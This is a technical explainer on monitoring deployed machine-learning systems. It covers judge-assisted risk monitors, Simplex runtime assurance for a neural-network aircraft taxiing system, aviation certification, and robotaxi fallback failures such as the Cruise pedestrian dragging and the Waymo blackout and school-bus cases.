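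Monitors that track inputs can have the same problem. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) found that the median delay of an existing monitor of this type grew roughly ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 normal cases.

### Adding unlabelled cases

The method of Podkopaev and Ramdas learns nothing from a case without a label. Zhang and colleagues add a second model, here called the judge, which predicts the correct answer for every case. The predicted loss is the loss that the deployed model would have if the judge were right. With N unlabelled cases and n labelled ones, the estimated risk is

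$$\hat R=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde u_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i-\tilde u_i)$$

where u is the true loss and ũ the predicted loss. The first term is the average predicted loss on unlabelled cases. It is precise because N is large, but wrong to the extent that the judge is wrong. The second term measures that error on the labelled cases, where both losses are available. If both groups are random samples from the same population, the predicted losses cancel on average and the true risk remains. This holds however bad the judge is.

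For example, suppose the predicted loss averages 0.08 on 10,000 unlabelled cases, and the correction averages +0.03 on 200 labelled ones. The estimated risk is their sum, 0.11. If true and predicted loss differ on 5% of cases, the standard error is about 0.016, compared with 0.022 using the 200 labels alone. The team would need nearly 400 labels to reach 0.016 without the predictions. More unlabelled cases would hardly help, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the correction.

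A poor judge makes the estimate worse. In this example, if the two losses differed on more than about 10% of cases, the team would do better to ignore the judge. Zhang and colleagues therefore multiply the predicted losses in both terms by a weight η. A weight of 0 leaves only the labelled cases, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. The best weight in this example would be about 0.8. Their monitor recalculates the weight at every step from the previous 60 steps, leaving out the current cases because a weight fitted to the same data could bias the estimate.

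The bound applies to numbers between 0 and 1, but with a weight of 1 a single step's estimate can lie anywhere between −1 and 2, so it has to be rescaled, which loosens the bound. The judge speeds up detection only if it reduces the variance enough to make up for this. A bad judge with a fixed weight of 1 can make the monitor slower than using labels alone.

### What the experiments found

In the main experiments, each step supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones. Zhang and colleagues compared their monitor with the labelled monitor of Podkopaev and Ramdas and with a later monitor that uses no labels after release.

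The image test used photographs with gradually increasing noise, and a much larger network as the judge. The running risk passed the limit at step 600. The new monitor raised the alarm at about step 760 and the labelled one at about step 800, while the label-free one raised no alarm during the test. The new monitor therefore shortened the labelled monitor's delay of about 200 steps by about 40, a modest gain.

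The language-model test used multiple-choice and similar questions from five sets, including general knowledge, common sense and medicine. The deployed model was Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model with about two billion parameters. The judge answered the same questions, and the deployed model's answer counted as a predicted error if the two differed. From step 200, the researchers introduced questions that a larger model from the same family had failed to answer correctly. The running risk passed the limit at step 280. Labels alone produced an alarm at about step 530, and the results with a judge depended on its quality:

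| Judge | Average step of the alarm | Steps since the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (labels only) | about 530 | about 250 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 509 | 229 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 498 | 218 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 477 | 197 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 472 | 192 |
| GPT-4.1 | 450 | 170 |

The best judge cut the delay by about a third, which saved 80 human labels, but GPT-4.1 had to answer 16 questions at every step, or about 7,200 by the time of the alarm. This is worthwhile if a label takes an hour of a specialist's time, but not if it takes a few seconds. For users, the delay is also longer than the last column shows. The hard questions began at step 200, and even with the best judge, the alarm came 250 steps later.

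All five judges were larger than the deployed model. A company running the strongest model available has no better model to use as a judge, but it can try using the deployed model to judge its own answers. In the image test, doing so triggered the alarm at about step 760 instead of 790. This works only if the loss accounts for the model's confidence, because a model that just marked its answers right or wrong would mark them all right.

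Zhang and colleagues also tested a radio receiver, where labels take almost no effort to get because the phone regularly transmits symbols whose values are set in advance. Here too, the new monitor was faster on average than monitoring with labels alone.

To check for false alarms, the researchers ran the language-model monitor many times without a harmful shift, and the share of runs with an alarm stayed below the 15% target throughout. But their experiments allowed by default a 25% chance of a false alarm, 20% from the bound on new data and 5% from the baseline, and many teams would want a lower figure. By the logic of the gambling game, reducing the 20% to 5% would nearly double the evidence needed, so delays in practice could be considerably longer than those in the table.

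### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee that Zhang and colleagues call assumption-free holds for any kind of shift and any judge, but only if the labelled and unlabelled cases at each step are random samples from the same population. In practice, labels often come from the cases that are easiest to settle. Suppose that in the earlier example staff label 200 simple cases, and the judge is right about all of them. The correction is then zero, and the estimate falls from 0.11 to 0.08. The standard error also falls, to about 0.003, so the estimate is wrong but looks more precise. Collecting more labels in the same way doesn't help. The team has to choose cases at random and make sure all of them get labelled, including the hard ones.

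Random selection doesn't help when acting on a prediction changes its label, as sepsis treatment can, or when labels arrive late. If a team waits for late labels, the guarantee still holds but the alarm comes late. The team can instead combine this week's predicted losses with last month's correction, but this assumes that the judge still makes the same errors, and a shift may well have changed them. Zhang and colleagues tried a version for labels that arrive only every few steps, and it still beat using labels alone. Between labels, however, it relies on the label-free method, which assumes that a substitute score tracks the true loss well enough.

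An average can also hide serious harm to a small group. If a model's error rate rises from 10% to 40% for 5% of its users and stays the same for everyone else, the overall rate rises by 1.5 points. A monitor with a tolerance of 5 points should not raise an alarm, however much data it receives. A separate monitor for the group would detect the problem eventually, but a random sample of 200 labels contains only about ten from that group. The team would also have to divide its false-alarm allowance among all the groups it monitors.

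Statistical guarantees of this kind depend on assumptions about how successive observations relate to each other. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) warns that dependence among a forecasting model's errors can carry over to a monitor's scores, and that this dependence can become stronger when a system adapts during use.

### Choosing when to pay for a label

If a team labels one case in every 100, a failure that begins just after a labelled case will go unchecked for the next 99 cases. Cao proves that no rule that uses only past labels to decide when to label can avoid this wait in the worst case. This wait adds to the time needed to collect evidence.

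Tests on inputs can shorten the detection delay. In Cao's design, a shift in the inputs makes the monitor request a label for every case until the inputs look normal again, but only the labels can trigger an alarm. This is a sensible use for two-sample tests, since a false trigger adds some labelling work but does not by itself take a healthy model out of service. After a harmless shift, however, the monitor may request nearly every label, so a move like the one from California to DC could use up a year's labelling budget to establish that the model had improved. Testing the inputs also doesn't help under pure concept drift, so a hybrid version reserves part of the budget for labels requested regardless of the inputs.

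### Estimating performance before the labels arrive

Banerjee and Raju (2026) object in *CENTRY* that monitors like Zhang and colleagues' detect excessive risk but not its source. Their proposal infers whether data, hardware or the model is responsible, but it is mainly theoretical. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) offer a more practical approach to part of the problem, and it needs no new labels.

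They use the example of a music streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening might fall because people are listening less, in which case more of them will probably leave. It might also fall because a failed join between two database tables has filled the listening field with zeros, in which case subscribers are no more likely to leave than before. The model receives the same inputs in both cases, but its accuracy changes differently.

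The method recreates current conditions in old data whose labels are known. Engineers use pipeline records, such as the share of failed joins or the age of stored data, to identify what has broken, then introduce the same faults into the old data. They give more weight to old customers who resemble current ones, judging resemblance only by fields the faults have not affected. They then run the model on this adjusted data and score its predictions against the old labels.

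In tests with missing data at the streaming service, assuming that nothing had changed produced accuracy estimates that were off by 13.5 points on average. Reweighting customers alone reduced this error to 4.9 points, and reproducing the faults as well reduced it to 3.0. The combined method was usually the most accurate across the researchers' datasets, but assuming no change worked better for one measure of a loan-default model with missing data. The researchers simulated all the faults and, in the main tests, assumed that engineers had correctly identified every one. The estimates became less accurate when some faults went unidentified.

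The same procedure can estimate how much a repair would help. In week 6 of a 12-week demonstration, the most conspicuous fault was in the join to the customer profiles, which was failing for a substantial share of users. Repairing it would have helped little, and the best repair was to a list of payment types that had changed.

In week 8, the share of customers leaving nearly doubled and the model's performance dropped sharply, but the method did not detect the drop. The researchers did not establish the cause. Customers similar to the earlier ones may have become more likely to leave, a change that reweighting old customers cannot reproduce. A monitor based on labels could have detected the drop, but in this demonstration the labels took 37 days to arrive.

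## An aircraft that switches from a learned controller to a simpler one

A taxiing aircraft that drifts off course can leave the runway within seconds, so its monitor cannot wait for labels as a streaming service's can. A second sensor can measure the aircraft's real position at almost any moment, which provides something close to a ground-truth label in time to act. Runtime assurance uses such measurements to switch control from a component that nobody has been able to verify to a simpler one.

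TaxiNet, an experimental taxiing system from Boeing, uses a neural network to process images from a forward-facing camera on the aircraft's right wing. From each image, the network estimates the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline, and the heading error, which is the angle between its course and that line. A handwritten controller then converts the two estimates into a steering angle. Only the perception is learned, but the steering can be no better than the estimates. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline, according to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a network for the same task with about 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters.

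Under DO-178C, the aviation software standard, developers must show that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. With ordinary code, they run tests based on the requirements and then look for code that no test has reached, since it may do something nobody asked for. This check is useless for a neural network. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) points out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100% coverage.

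### The Simplex architecture

Engineers faced a milder form of this problem long before neural networks, because some conventional controllers were too complicated to verify. "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity", a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, presents a solution called the Simplex architecture. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

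The system has a complex controller that performs well but may contain errors, and another that is simple enough for engineers to prove it safe. A decision module monitors the system's state and switches to the simple controller if staying with the complex one could violate safety. As Mehmood et al. (2021) note, the guarantee depends on the simple controller and the decision module, so engineers have to be able to trust both. They don't need to know anything about the complex controller, which could be a neural network or even one that produces random commands.

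The decision module checks whether the aircraft will still be in a state from which the simple controller can save it. It doesn't check whether each command is correct. A program that sorts a list can check the result before using it, but there is often no way to tell whether a steering command was the right one. Checking the aircraft's state is enough because a bad command is harmless if the switch to the simple controller comes in time.

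Boeing's 777 airliner has a similar pairing. The Purdue University slides *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describe a sophisticated new primary flight controller backed up by an older one based on the 747's.

### How early the switch must come

Suppose the fallback is to brake to a halt. The monitor may finish a check just before the aircraft becomes unsafe without intervention, so a whole checking interval can pass before the next check. The sensors then take time to produce a measurement, the decision module to process it, and the brakes to act. If the interval and these delays add up to T, an aircraft moving at speed v covers a distance vT before it starts to slow down. Braking at a deceleration a takes a further distance of v²/(2a).

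Only part of this movement is towards the edge. If the aircraft is travelling at an angle θ to the centreline, the sideways part is the distance multiplied by sin θ. The measured position may also be wrong by up to e. If d is the measured distance from the outermost wheel to the runway edge, the monitor can leave the network in control only while

$$d > e+\sin\theta\left(vT+\frac{v^2}{2a}\right)$$

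In an invented example, an aircraft's outermost wheel is 12 metres from the edge when the aircraft is on the centreline. The aircraft is taxiing at 10 metres per second, about 19 knots, and veering off at 5 degrees. T is one second, the brakes slow the aircraft by 2 metres per second every second, and the position error is at most 1 metre. The aircraft covers 10 metres before the brakes act and 25 metres while they do, which moves it about 3.1 metres sideways. With the 1 metre of possible position error added, the switch has to come while the wheel is still 4.1 metres from the edge, when the aircraft is 7.9 metres off the centreline.

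Changing one assumption at a time gives very different limits:

| Assumption changed | Sideways movement before stopping | Margin needed | Latest switch, measured from centreline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 m | 4.1 m | 7.9 m |
| Speed of 5 m/s | 1.0 m | 2.0 m | 10.0 m |
| Brakes at half strength | 5.2 m | 6.2 m | 5.8 m |
| Network turns the aircraft towards the edge at 10° per second until the brakes act | 8.2 m | 9.2 m | 2.8 m |

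A guarantee depends on the last row. The formula assumes a constant heading, but a faulty network can keep steering the wrong way during the second before the switch takes effect. If engineers can't predict what the network will do, they have to assume the worst that the steering allows.

A large margin can cause unnecessary stops. With a position error of 1 metre, the limit is 2.8 metres, which is still outside the 1.5-metre band in which Boeing wanted the aircraft to stay. If the error were 3 metres, the limit would shrink to 0.8 metres, and the monitor would stop aircraft that were meeting the requirement. Stopping early isn't a safe way to make up for poor measurements, because a stationary aircraft on a runway is itself a hazard.

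The brakes are a weak point in the argument. With a margin of 4.1 metres and brakes at half strength, the aircraft would run more than a metre over the edge even if the position measurement were perfect. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out more generally that Simplex deals with software failures, but a physical failure can change how the system responds to commands, and the original design may then no longer work. Their extended version, RSimplex, adds a monitor for uncertainty in that response and control methods that tolerate it. The simplest alternative is to calculate the margin for the weakest brakes the aircraft might have, but this causes more needless stops when the brakes are healthy.

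Even a simple controller can be hard to prove safe, and Mehmood et al. address this weakness with Black-Box Simplex. Their backup controller is also unverified, but it produces a sequence of commands in advance. The decision module checks each sequence before relying on it and stores the last safe one. If a later check fails, the system follows the stored sequence to safety. The backup controller therefore doesn't have to be proved safe, but the check must be shown to predict the system's movements correctly and finish in time.

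### Monitoring the taxiing network

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration of runtime assurance for taxiing aircraft. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the avionics company Collins Aerospace was working with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota in a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. The system had three commands (normal, slow and halt) and no second steering controller to fall back on.

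The Slow command reduces the margin the aircraft needs. In the example above, halving the speed cuts it from 4.1 metres to 2.0. Slowing down also gives the network time to produce better estimates and the monitors time to reduce the uncertainty in theirs, so the aircraft may not have to stop. The system chose a command based on the aircraft's current position and where it would come to rest if it braked.

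Three monitors estimated the cross-track error independently of the network:

- The GPS monitor, which was the preferred one, added up measured velocity over time.
- The computer-vision monitor found the centreline in an image by conventional edge and pattern detection. It took over if GPS was unavailable or had the larger error, and its estimates also served to reset the GPS position.
- The inertial monitor added up measured acceleration, starting from the best estimate of the other two, and was the last resort when neither was available.

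The order follows from how the errors grow, shown here with invented error sizes. A constant velocity error of 0.05 metres per second produces a position error of 3 metres after a minute, which is why the GPS monitor needs resetting. A constant acceleration error produces a position error that grows with the square of time. An error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces half a metre after 10 seconds but 18 metres after a minute, so the inertial monitor can cover a short gap but can't guide a long taxi.

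A fourth monitor checked whether the network's input resembled its training data. Like the two-sample tests on inputs, this check can react to harmless differences. Cofer's design used it to help decide when the aircraft could recover from a temporary slow or halt command. This role is sensible because by then another monitor has already measured a problem with the aircraft's position.

The team used formal specifications to generate two pieces of software, one that selects a monitor and one that issues the commands, along with proofs that each matches its specification. The proofs don't show that the specifications are right, so if a specification contains the wrong braking distance, the software will use it.

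### What the demonstration showed

To create a realistic defect, the researchers trained networks on too narrow a range of images. They trained one on morning images only and ran it at 16:00, and another on afternoon images only and ran it at noon. This kind of dataset shift would be easy to miss before release, because the first network would have scored well on a test set of other morning images.

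Cofer presented runs before and after adding the monitors. Once added, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe, in one case by slowing or halting it based on its predicted position. The demonstration is evidence that the switch can work against this kind of defect, but the presentation doesn't include data on how often the aircraft stayed within its limits, how often it stopped unnecessarily, or the speeds and distances involved.

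To show by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1 run in 100,000 ends outside the limits, a team would need about 300,000 runs without a failure. At 30 seconds each, the length of the simulated runs in *Formal Analysis and Redesign*, those runs would take 2,500 hours of simulation and would still cover only the conditions that the simulator can reproduce. The margin calculation matters because it covers every possible output of the network, including those that no test has produced.

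The rate of needless stops is easier to measure and probably determines whether anyone would use the system. Suppose a monitor makes ten checks a second during a ten-minute taxi, and each check has a 1 in 100,000 chance of wrongly stopping the aircraft. If the checks were independent, about 6% of taxis would include a needless stop. Errors in successive checks tend to occur together, which would lower that figure, but the stops would still be noticeable at an airport with hundreds of flights a day.

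Cofer also raised the more basic question of whether engineers can always define monitors and a fallback that are easier to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, because the safety requirement concerns the aircraft's position, which several older technologies measure. Recognising an unexpected obstacle in a camera image is harder. If no simpler method can recognise the obstacle, engineers cannot build a simpler monitor to detect that the network has missed it.

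### Why two channels are not a million to one

Aircraft designers also protect against faults by duplicating components. The Purdue slides describe the 777's flight-control computers as "triple-triple" redundant, with three channels that each contain three processors of different makes. If two channels each fail once in 1,000 uses, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses.

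Now let p be the failure rate of each channel and β the share of its failures that come from a cause affecting both, such as a power cut or a mistake in a shared specification. Then

$$P(\text{both fail})=\beta p+\big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

With p at 1 in 1,000, the first term soon dominates:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Joint failures per million uses |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 1% | 11 |
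| 5% | 51 |
| 10% | 101 |

If 1% of failures affect all three channels, adding the third lowers the joint failure rate only from 11 per million to 10, whereas the rate would be 1 per billion if the channels failed independently. Once there are two channels, removing common causes therefore lowers the rate far more than adding a third.

Two neural networks can fail together even if they share no hardware or code. Suppose each fails on 1 use in 10,000 in familiar light and 1 in 10 in unfamiliar light, and 0.9% of uses are in unfamiliar light. Each then fails about once in 1,000 uses overall. If their failures are independent within each kind of light, both fail on 1 in 100 uses in unfamiliar light. They therefore fail together on about 90 uses per million overall, whereas multiplying their overall failure rates would give only 1 per million.

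The two networks make errors together because the same conditions are difficult for both. Training them from different random starting points, or giving them different numbers of layers, does not make up for the afternoon images missing from both training sets. In Cofer's demonstration, a second network trained on the same morning images would have been a poor monitor at 16:00. The language-model test by Zhang and colleagues provides indirect evidence of shared errors, because the questions a larger model got wrong also raised the smaller one's error rate. Similar training could explain this, or the questions could be hard for any model, but either would cause redundant networks to fail together.

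The GPS and inertial monitors are a better safeguard because changes in light don't affect them. The vision monitor uses a conventional algorithm, but it is less independent of the network because low sun could hide the centreline from both. A dirty lens could do the same if they share a camera.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a system that checks a single network's output for inconsistencies, using a method adapted from GPS receivers. A receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can test whether their signals are consistent with one position. The landing system applies the same test to the features its network detects in an image, each of which has an uncertainty estimate. The test should catch one misplaced feature, but it would probably miss an error that moves all the features together, because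 they would still be consistent with each other. The uncertainty estimates also assume that errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, an assumption that may be least accurate in the unfamiliar conditions where the check matters most.

### What aviation authorities accept

Cofer's team based its architecture on the 2017 edition of ASTM F3269, a standard practice for keeping the flight behaviour of uncrewed aircraft with "complex functions" within safe bounds. According to Cofer, the aim was for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to accept the monitors and architecture as sufficient, so that a manufacturer could keep improving a complex function, such as a neural network, without having the whole aircraft certified again.

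Regulators have so far been more cautious. Aviation assigns each function a design assurance level from A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for those whose failure would not affect safety. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will initially accept no machine-learning components at levels A or B, and only those trained offline with supervised learning at lower levels. They add that EASA won't relax the requirements just because the component is part of a larger system. A manufacturer may still be able to argue that a verified monitor should affect the network's level, but once that level is set, the network has to meet it in full.

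The FAA distinguishes between "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, and "learning" AI, which continues to adapt in operation. Its first approvals will cover only learned AI. Its early test case was a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots but does not steer the aircraft. Collins chose a level D function in which the pilot makes the decision, and the FAA agreed on a method for showing that the network complies with existing rules.

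Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are still jointly drafting the main international standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983 / ED-324. As of August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) described a first issue that covers only supervised offline learning, rules out learning in operation and goes no higher than level C. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), posted in June 2026, still listed ED-324 as under development, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target of 31 December 2026.

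EASA needs the draft soon enough to support its own rules under the EU's AI Act. The FAA objects that the draft focuses on how a model is developed, and wants evidence about the model that flies. The FAA has the stronger point for post-deployment monitoring. A careful training process can't show how a network will respond to a runway missing from its data, but measurements of the finished model's error and sensitivity at least provide a baseline for comparison.

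EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had still not responded to them in September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation. A draft concept paper from EASA (2026) extends its technical guidance to advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent, and to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. A developer can complete that training in a simulator before release, so covering it in the guidance does not by itself permit learning in flight.

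None of these initial policies or drafts includes a way to approve a network that changes its own parameters in flight. Freezing the network's parameters removes one source of later failure, but the runway, the light and the brakes can still change. EASA (2026) therefore suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect and manage data drift, declining performance and unexpected behaviour after deployment. If those checks show that a taxiing network performs badly in the afternoon, the manufacturer has to retrain it on the ground and get the new version approved. Until then, the aircraft depends on its monitors and may stop more often.

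## Driverless cars that stop when they are unsure

Stopping is also the usual fallback for robotaxis, but a driverless car that stops in a city street can block a fire engine, and there is no driver on board to move it. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, describes its system as Level 4 on SAE International's scale of automation. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), explains that a Level 4 system does all the driving within certain areas or conditions and has to reach a safe stop without human help if something fails.

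Those areas and conditions make up the car's operational design domain. It might be the mapped streets of one city, up to a certain speed, in any weather except snow. When the trip can't continue, the car should reach a stable, stopped state called a minimal risk condition. The name is misleading because the stop only has to reduce the risk of a crash and need not minimize it, as Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

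### Detecting the edge of the domain

A car can check some limits directly. Its position on the map shows whether it is about to leave the permitted area, and self-tests can show that a sensor has stopped working. Fog is harder to judge because it reduces visibility gradually, so engineers have to choose a threshold. The hardest conditions to detect are those that confuse the car's perception. If the software doesn't recognise a row of traffic cones, it may not register that the car has entered a construction zone. The only signs may then be indirect, such as predictions that keep changing or a rise in requests for help.

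The operator can also use information that no single car has, such as a weather forecast. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), Waymo tracked an approaching storm, reduced its fleet and then paused the service around 11 a.m. Even so, one car blocked a flooded intersection in San Francisco.

A regulator can also narrow the domain. A day before the storm, KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had ordered Waymo off the freeways. Waymo said the order followed recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

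### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco next to a Nissan with a human driver. Koopman reconstructed what happened next from two investigations that Cruise had commissioned, one by the engineering consultancy Exponent and one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The times below are measured from the moment the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

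| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk ahead, after the light has turned green for the cars | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and soon stops in the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi sends steering and braking commands | 19.1 mph |
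| 0 | The robotaxi hits her, and its software registers a side impact | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops with her underneath | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over | up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode | slowing |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

Braking at −0.78 seconds would have avoided the collision. The robotaxi had also more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She was, but the extra speed left less time to react when the Nissan threw her back.

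The car had already reached a stable stop at 1.78 seconds. It could have stayed there without any understanding of what had happened, but it needed that understanding to pull over safely, and the software had most of it wrong. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the software was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. Unlike the fallback in a Simplex design, Cruise's pull-over depended on the same perception that had just failed.

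The woman's body resisted the car's movement until a front wheel spun. This wheel slip indicated only that the car was not moving normally, but that was enough to make it stop early. Otherwise it might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. The design was inadequate for the situation, so a monitor that looked only for broken components would probably have missed the problem.

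Remote assistance staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman therefore recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after any collision it detects, even if it blocks traffic. He suggests that public criticism of earlier Cruise cars stranded in the road may have encouraged a design that pulls over instead. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars in November 2023. Its description of the defect, quoted by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), says the cars could pull over "instead of remaining stationary".

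Waiting can work, as it did in January 2026 after a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The car stopped in its lane almost immediately, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

### When every car needs help at once

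The number of available staff limits how much remote help cars can get. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but a spike in requests created a backlog, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

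Waymo testified that its cars coped fairly well early in the blackout, but that requests increasingly overloaded its remote staff as the outage continued into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reports. At 4 p.m. the company said it was still serving the city, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). At 5:46 the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire, and at 6 the company paused the service.

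A small example shows how a fallback that suits one car can fail for a fleet. Suppose 300 cars are in the dark area, and 20 remote staff can each answer one request a minute. A car that has made a request stays put until it gets an answer. Let N be the number of cars, r the number of requests each moving car makes per minute, and C the number the staff can answer per minute. Once the staff are overloaded, the number of moving cars settles at the level that produces exactly C requests a minute, so

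$$\text{stopped cars}=N-\frac{C}{r}$$

Dividing the number of stopped cars by C gives the average length of each stop.

| Time between a moving car's requests | Time to answer one | Cars moving | Cars stopped | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1 minute | 290 | 10 | 1 minute |
| 10 minutes | 1 minute | 200 | 100 | 5 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 1 minute | 100 | 200 | 10 minutes |
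| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 100 | 200 | 20 minutes |

In the first row, the staff have time to spare, so each car waits only for its own answer. When each moving car makes requests three times as often, ten times as many cars are stopped. In the last row, gridlock makes each request harder to resolve. This is plausible because Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order.

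The cars were designed to handle a dark traffic light, but when hundreds went dark at once, the cars sent more requests than Waymo's staff could handle. Because a power cut affects many cars together, planning for the average number of requests is as misleading as assuming that two aircraft channels fail independently. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that the surge also delayed answers on Waymo's hotline for first responders. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and that emergency staff waited 53 minutes on hold in at least one case.

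The number of cars that stalled is less certain. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that in January Waymo told a state regulator only of a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed first responders. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian article that summarises reporting by Fast Company, gives figures from a later hearing of nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or more and about 60 cars that people had to remove by hand. If these figures are right, the cars made roughly one long stop for every four dark traffic lights they crossed, although some of the stops may have happened elsewhere.

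In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), former NHTSA adviser Missy Cummings argued for backup remote operations. In the third row of the example, keeping every stop to one minute would take about 50 staff instead of 20, and most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day. Waymo chose instead to reduce the number of requests. It can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage so that cars can cross dark intersections without contacting anyone, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This addresses the cause of the backlog but removes a check that Waymo had added out of caution, so the company needs evidence that its cars cross these intersections safely on their own.

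The message also helps only with power cuts. A different emergency could produce a similar surge of requests, so the operator should monitor the queue itself. In the example's second row, the cars make 30 requests a minute at first and the staff answer 20, so the backlog would be visible within minutes. The operator could then stop sending cars into the area before most of them were stuck. Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), called the blackout an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

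### An update that made cars leave school buses too early

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In autumn 2025 Waymo cars began to stop for such buses and then drive on too soon. Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars' software already included a feature to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software could wrongly determine that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and make the car move off.

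The feature and the new prediction method could fail in combination even if neither was defective alone. A regression test could have caught the problem before release only if it included school buses in situations that triggered the feature. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and its field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove past the bus's extended stop arm. In October, engineers investigated a rise in these events and identified the cause.

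People outside Waymo had better evidence than most critics of an AI system have. Cameras on the buses recorded the violations, and the Austin school district in Texas reported them to the police, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). The cameras were independent of Waymo's software and effectively supplied ground-truth labels. A video could show that the stop arm was out even when the software had determined that the car should move.

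Waymo decided on a fix on 30 October and deployed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized keeping out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus. The rollout ended eight weeks after the first known case. Waymo counted 12 citations and no collisions, and in December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The recall did not take any cars off the road because Waymo owned them all and had already updated them.

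The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were picking up and dropping off pupils. The pause would have narrowed the operational design domain by a few hours a day until the company could show that the fix worked. A district spokesperson told CBS News that Waymo refused.

### Violations after the fix

Waymo received at least four more violations between the update and late January 2026, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. The NTSB examined one violation, from 12 January, in detail. The car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. No one was hurt.

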